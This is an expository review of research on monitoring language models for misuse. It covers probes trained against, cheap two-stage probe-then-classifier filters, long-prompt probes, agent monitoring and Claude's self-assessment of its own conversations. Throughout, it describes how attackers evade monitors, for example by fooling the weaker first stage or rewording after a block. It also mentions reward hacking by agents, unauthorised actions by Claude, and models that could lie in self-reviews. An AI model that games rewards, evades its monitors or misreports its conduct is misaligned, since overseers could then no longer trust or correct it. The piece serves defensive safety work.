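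These broken responses made up a large share of the total, especially for Mistral. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* instead emphasises harmless reinterpretations and changes of subject, some of which open with flattery. A model can therefore score low on harmfulness and still answer poorly, because a probe penalises harmful text without specifying what the model should write instead.

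The damage was less visible on ordinary tasks. Libon and colleagues selected models that kept at least 95% of their original average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The trained models refused no more than 6% of 250 safe prompts from XSTest. In a separate honesty experiment, training Qwen3-14B against an updated linear probe raised its score from 0.47 to 0.63, and its answers stayed coherent.

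The reduction in harmful answers persisted when refusal directions were removed, but not after fine-tuning on harmless conversations. Removing the directions changed the harmfulness scores of the models trained with updated probes by −0.03 to +0.07, but raised the score of the standard Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76. This makes sense if the trained models no longer depended on refusal. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the score of the Llama model trained with an updated polytope from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard model's score stayed at about 0.12.

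Developers also need to know whether they can still monitor a model trained against a probe. Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the models trained with updated probes and obtained AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 on held-out texts, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. New probes also worked on the models trained with frozen probes, so those models still contained information about harm even where the original probe failed. But when the researchers restarted the probe at each step, harm became harder to detect in some later layers.

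Most of the texts used to compute these AUROCs came from sources other than the trained model, so the AUROCs do not show how well a probe would predict the harmful answers that model still gives. In the harmless dessert recipe, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers present this as evidence that the harmful concept remains detectable, but a monitor that relied on the highest token score could have raised a false alarm.

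## Probes and self-review in monitoring systems

Developers mostly use probes to screen a model's traffic without changing the model. The monitor runs on every exchange, and nearly all are harmless, so keeping its cost low is very important. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. Two cheaper approaches reuse computation the model has already done. A probe uses the activations from the original exchange, and in self-review, the same model assesses the conversation it has just processed.

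### Cheap filters and the two-stage design

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, compared linear probes with dedicated classifiers of several sizes. The training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. One probe used the average activation over the whole prompt. It did worse than a classifier that costs 0.6% as much to run as the monitored model, because a short dangerous passage barely changes the average of a long prompt. Another probe scored every token and kept a moving average:

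average at token t = 0.5 × score at token t + 0.5 × average at token t − 1

The prompt's score was the highest value the average reached. This probe's accuracy fell between those of classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much computation as the monitored model, although the probe added almost none.

The researchers then used the probe as a first stage that passes suspicious prompts to an expensive classifier. If f is the share of harmless prompts that the probe passes on, then:

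total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

Suppose the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the monitored model, the second classifier uses as much as the model, and f, the share of prompts sent to the classifier, is 5%. The total is then 5.1% of the model's compute, compared with 100% if the classifier checked every prompt. In the experiments, the two-stage design cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. At some settings it was slightly more accurate than the classifier alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier made different errors and the probe cleared harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged.

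The study did not test attackers who target the probe. This matters for a two-stage system because a prompt that the first stage clears never reaches the second, so an attacker only has to fool the first, weaker classifier.

### Constitutional Classifiers++ step by step

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) develops this design into a system for production use. Anthropic's earlier safeguards checked prompts and answers separately, and attackers got past them by scattering a request through harmless text or having the model disguise its answer. The new classifiers read each answer together with its prompt.

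The first stage is a linear probe that scores every token, using the activations from all layers at once. About 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attack attempts succeeded against this probe, and more succeeded against probes that read fewer layers.

The second step is smoothing. In training, the researchers average the scores over a window of 16 tokens so that one unusual token cannot mark a whole exchange as harmful. In deployment, they replace the window with a moving average, which requires storing only one number.

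The third step is the weighted loss, in which the prediction at each token counts more if its score is higher:

weight of token t = exp(smoothed score at t) / sum of exp(smoothed score) over all tokens

If an exchange has smoothed scores of −4, 0 and 3 at three points, their weights in the loss are about 0.001, 0.047 and 0.952. For a harmful exchange, the low first score adds little to the loss, which is 0.08, compared with 1.59 under equal weights. For a harmless exchange, the high last score is a confident false alarm and accounts for most of the loss, which is 2.93 instead of 1.25. This heavy penalty suits a system in which a single alarm can stop an answer.

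The last step is escalation. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares four systems and gives the compute each uses relative to the older safeguards, not to the model those safeguards protect. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the target questions, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

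| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

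The reduction in compute is large and clear. The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. They found only one in 198,000 attempts, compared with about 3.7 expected at the oldest system's rate, and that difference could be luck. The researchers also changed the questions and the testers' rewards between rounds.

The refusal rate comes from a month-long trial in December 2025 on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so roughly one escalated exchange in 110 ended in a flag. Some of those flags must have been correct, so the system would have wrongly refused less than 0.05% of traffic. The trial doesn't measure recall, since nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the traffic contained.

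The probe also improved the final decision. Combining it with a text classifier stopped more of the recorded attacks than combining two text classifiers did. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and a text classifier's scores on these attacks was also lower than the correlation between two text classifiers' scores. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

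### Very long prompts

A probe that works on short prompts can fail on long ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on prompts with a great deal of code, often more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates in percent, and its last column covers attacks that another model had rewritten as stories to hide their purpose.

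| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 75.4 | 14.2 |
| Selected nonlinear probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 11.5 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 6.1 | 0.7 | 19.7 | 20.7 |

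Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens can hide a short attack in a long prompt. If a 100-token attack scores 5 per token and the other 899,900 tokens score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest moving average fixes this, but the longer a harmless text is, the more likely its score is to cross the threshold by chance. The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, then computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It avoids both problems fairly well and did not need training on long prompts, which would have cost about 22 times as much.

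Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a text monitor. Their system uses the probe's result when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends only the cases in between to Gemini. One such combination had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide and overlap. The work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor, and the last column of the table supports this.

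### Monitoring agents during long tasks

An agent's session can mix harmless work, harmful requests and refusals, so a single label for the whole session does not show a developer when to intervene. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) instead label individual passages, each covering one request, action or explanation. Their probe is nonlinear, has about 350,000 parameters, and keeps a running summary of the conversation. Their employer, Reflection AI, develops both the probe and the model it monitors.

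The researchers chose a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. At that setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test set, while Kimi K3, a large model acting as a text monitor, caught 72.7%. The comparison favors the probe because the same language-model judge labeled both the training and the test passages, after answering many questions about each one. The probe had learned that judge's policy from about a million examples, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt and one call per passage. On single requests from another benchmark, the text monitors did better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

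The probe had higher recall on harmful requests than on harmful assistance. When the researchers replayed attacks that had succeeded against the model, the probe reduced the share of all attempts that succeeded undetected from 8.27% to 0.56%. Most alarms came before the answer began, so this result mainly shows that the probe recognises harmful requests. The attackers also had no feedback from the probe, so they could not adapt to it.

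A probe adds little arithmetic, but running one on live traffic still slows the system. When the probe shared the model's processors and 64 people used the system at once, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, because the system holds back each token until its score arrives. When the probe had its own processor, output fell by only 0.6%.

Agents can also misbehave without a harmful request. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by copying a stored answer. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for this behavior. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire measured reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks.

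The researchers found a direction by taking the difference of means on simple synthetic code examples. The ordinary internet texts that score highest along it include a passage about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests. Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that language models miss when they read the agent's written reasoning, and that the probes work well beyond their training data.

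The internet texts are good evidence that the direction responds to the idea of gaming a measure. They are weaker evidence for the title's claim that models know what they are doing, because a model could represent the idea without applying it to its own behavior. The high rate of reward hacking inflates precision, so a monitor's false-positive rate on honest runs is more informative than its precision.

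### Cases where probes add little

Probes often lose their accuracy advantage over text monitors when the monitors have similar training or a well-chosen threshold. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared four probes with two text monitors on answers that Qwen2.5-32B wrote itself. On complete answers, the text monitors had AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.996, and the best probe had 0.982.

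The gap was larger when the researchers fixed thresholds that gave a 5% false-positive rate on calibration data. On the test data, the probe with the highest AUROC caught 98.6% of harmful answers but flagged 19.0% of safe ones. The text guard Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 96.8% of harmful answers and flagged 5.6% of safe ones.

Results were closer during generation. Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 94.8% of harmful answers, typically after 3% of the text, and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe answers. The best probe for this task caught 91.3%, typically after 14% of the text, and wrongly flagged 1.7%. The same guard performed much worse in the tests of *AERIC*, where it ran at its default threshold. The choice of threshold therefore probably explains part of the difference between the two studies.

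The guard still needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation as the probes. Probes are this efficient only when they reuse activations from the model that wrote the answer. In another experiment, Guan and colleagues ran finished answers from a 14-billion-parameter model through the larger Qwen2.5-32B to obtain activations for a probe. Blocking the answers the probe flagged reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 50.0% to 4.2%, while refusals of safe requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. But the extra pass through a larger model removes the saving in computation, and blocking answers flagged by text monitors also reduced jailbreaks.

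In this study, steering with a probe's direction lowered the average success rate of one jailbreak only from 41.1% to 40.9%, while preference training lowered it to 2.7%.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic's self-assessment system, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), uses the model's written judgment instead of a probe. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether it involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a human should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation. Claude has already processed the conversation and stored the intermediate results, so it only has to read the instruction and write a few more tokens.

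Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5's assessments with a stronger classifier's flags. At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations the classifier flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the system, reports that the assessments add less than 2% to the computation and stay hidden from users and from later turns of the conversation. It also describes a test of four model sizes, in which the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. According to the article, Claude learned the task from assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and when the researchers left examples of fraud or cyberattacks out of training, recall on those subjects barely fell.

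The system is much less effective at blocking attacks as they happen. According to 凤凰网, blocking reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked attacker learns which message triggered the block and can reword it. Anthropic therefore runs the assessments in the background. Each night it groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety team. One review found more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse from a single customer.

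Grouping flags by account also helps with false alarms. With a 1% false positive rate, an innocent account with 100 conversations a day would receive an average of one false flag a day. If false flags were independent, the chance of five or more in a day would be only 0.3%. In practice they are not independent, because a security researcher, for example, may ask alarming but legitimate questions all day.

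### Leniency in same-context assessments

Claude assesses the conversation in a new turn immediately after its own answer. This is similar to the previous-turn format in which Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias. Using this format saves computation because the model would have to process the conversation again if it were moved into a neutral format.

There are two reasons to expect less leniency here than in those experiments. The main question is whether the user asked for something harmful, which Claude can answer without judging its own conduct. Training on a stronger model's assessments also penalises Claude for being more lenient than that model. But the system has also recorded cases in which Claude took actions users had not authorised, and when Claude assesses those cases, it is reviewing its own behaviour.

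The prompt may also affect the review. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O’Shei, 2026) notes that a separate moderation model has not been exposed to the persuasion that got the main model to cooperate. In self-assessment, the main model rereads the misleading context it has already accepted.

凤凰网 mentions two other limits: the model inherits its teacher model's blind spots, and a future model that deceives users in its answers could also lie in its assessments. Self-attribution bias can occur without any intent to deceive.

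The 78% figure does not show how much leniency remains, because the other 22% could come from attribution, a general failure to recognise the harm, or classifier errors. A direct test would give the same model the same conversations in a neutral format and compare the two sets of assessments.

Agreement with a classifier also differs from accuracy. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful, and the classifier flags 900 of them and no harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 78% of the 900, or 702. Its true recall is 70% if it misses all 100 that the classifier missed, and 80% if it catches them all. The lower figure is more likely if the two models tend to miss the same conversations. The measured false-positive rate can also be wrong, because a harmful conversation that only self-assessment flags counts as a false alarm.

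### A worked example with a million exchanges

A hypothetical pipeline shows how leniency would affect a two-stage system. The pipeline receives a million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful. A probe with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 800 harmful exchanges and 9,990 harmless ones. A reviewer then reads all 10,790.

| Stage | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
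|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| Probe, then reviewer with 90% recall | 720 | about 200 | 78% |
| Probe, then lenient reviewer with 60% recall | 480 | about 200 | 71% |

The reviewer has a 2% false-positive rate in both cases. Leniency makes it miss 240 more harmful exchanges but hardly changes the share of its flags that are correct, so a safety team that checked only the flagged cases could easily overlook the problem.

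The table combines harmful requests that the model refuses with those it answers. Probes tend to have low recall on the answered requests, and self-attribution bias would also apply mainly to those, because a model that refuses has little harm of its own to excuse. Suppose the model refuses 700 of the 1,000 harmful requests and answers 300. The probe catches 95% of the refused requests and 45% of the answered ones, which gives 665 + 135 = 800 as before. If the reviewer then flags 90% of the refused requests it receives but only 60% of the answered ones, the pipeline flags about 599 refused requests and 81 answered ones. Overall recall is 68%, but recall on the requests the model answered is 27%.

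Shared weaknesses matter even more when a developer uses the second monitor as a backup. Suppose the reviewer reads all traffic, and an alarm from either monitor is enough to flag an exchange. The probe misses 200 harmful exchanges. A reviewer with 90% recall whose errors are independent of the probe's would catch 180 of them, leaving 20. If the same framing causes errors in both monitors and the reviewer catches only half of the probe's misses, 100 remain. A reviewer with 60% recall could miss all 200, because the 400 harmful exchanges it misses could include every one the probe missed.

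Correlation between the probe's misses and the reviewer's can help in the two-stage version, where the reviewer never sees the exchanges that the probe clears. If the reviewer's overall recall is fixed, it would be better for its misses to fall on exchanges that the probe has already missed. The developer therefore needs to measure the reviewer's recall on the exchanges it will receive, and separately on answered requests.

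### Routing lenient reviews to an independent reviewer

A leniency predictor could help select which self-reviews to check. No study has yet trained one, so the following rates are also hypothetical. In the example, the lenient reviewer correctly clears about 9,790 harmless exchanges and wrongly clears 320 harmful ones. Leniency accounts for 240 of the 320, and the reviewer would have missed the other 80 anyway.

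Suppose the predictor selects 70% of the 240 lenient reviews and 10% of all the other cleared exchanges. An independent reviewer then receives 168 + 987 = 1,155 exchanges, of which about 176 are harmful. With 90% recall, this reviewer catches about 158 of them, raising the total caught from 480 to 638, and adds about 20 false alarms. This makes up about two thirds of the loss from leniency, while the independent reviewer sees only 11% of the exchanges that the probe flagged. Sending it 1,155 cleared exchanges chosen at random would recover only about 33 harmful ones.

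The predictor would have to read activations during the self-review, much as the probes in *Telling FIBS* read them during a follow-up question. It would be useful only if its errors differed from the reviewer's. If a persuasive prompt removes the harm signal from the activations, both the review and the predictor may miss the case.

Independence also depends on what the outside reviewer reads. Klain (2026), a software tester writing in *Confidently Incorrect*, discusses an Anthropic incident report in which an AI monitor reviewed more than 140,000 transcripts. The monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it was shown Claude's reasoning, which argued that the environment was simulated, and about 50% when it was shown only the actions and their results. A separate model can therefore adopt the first model's excuse, so a reviewer that checks for leniency should probably judge the actions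 before it reads any explanation.

### Recalibration

Thresholds need regular checks because false-positive rates change with the traffic. Guan and colleagues aimed for a rate of 5% with their probes, but got 10% to 19% on test data. Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions at a threshold meant for 5%. A rate below the target can also be a problem, because the developer may be missing harmful cases that a lower threshold would catch.

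In a two-stage system, drift first increases the reviewer's workload. If the probe in the worked example had a false-positive rate of 4% instead of 1%, it would send the reviewer about 40,800 exchanges, nearly four times as many.

A developer can estimate the false-positive rate from ordinary traffic, since almost all of it is harmless. With 10,000 exchanges and a true rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points. Recall is harder to measure because it requires harmful examples. With 100 harmful examples and a true recall of 80%, the standard error is 4 points. Old examples also may not resemble new attacks. If a developer has no labeled examples of a new kind of harm, single neurons may be a starting point. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search,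 though usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

The right threshold also depends on how much harm a miss could do. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wider "safety margin" than for earlier models, blocking more harmless requests to miss fewer dangerous ones. It later adjusted the safeguards for Fable 5.1 so that they raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch.

### Access to activations

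Running a probe on a model requires access to its activations. The company that hosts a closed model has this access, as does anyone who runs an open one, but a customer or an outside auditor usually doesn't. They can run the text through an open model and probe that instead. This requires an extra pass, and the activations then describe how the second model processes the text, so they may contain little about what the first model was going to do.

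Access to a model's activations may become more important as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without stating its reasoning. This could weaken monitors that read text, and Anthropic's interpretability team gives it as a reason to develop monitors that read activations.

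A probe with access to a model's activations can still miss harmful behaviour, because optimisation can produce activations that the probe doesn't detect. A developer who trains a model against a probe should therefore keep a separate monitor for evaluation.

### Audits by people

Many of the labels these systems rely on come from other language models. Human audits can reveal errors that the models share, but reading a random sample of traffic is inefficient. In the worked example, 200 of the 989,210 exchanges the probe clears are harmful, so auditors who read 10,000 cleared exchanges at random would expect to find about two harmful ones. They would find more by reading a larger share of the exchanges that scored just below the threshold, and could then weight the results to match the traffic as a whole. They should still read some low-scoring exchanges, since a monitor's most serious blind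 spots may be there.

An audit also requires records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that stopped the system from blocking harmful content and logging flagged traffic. Anthropic later had to search the raw transcripts for harmful biological content, using Claude Sonnet 5. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. As with self-assessment, these counts depend on what a language model recognised as harmful, so people would also need to read a sample of the transcripts it cleared.
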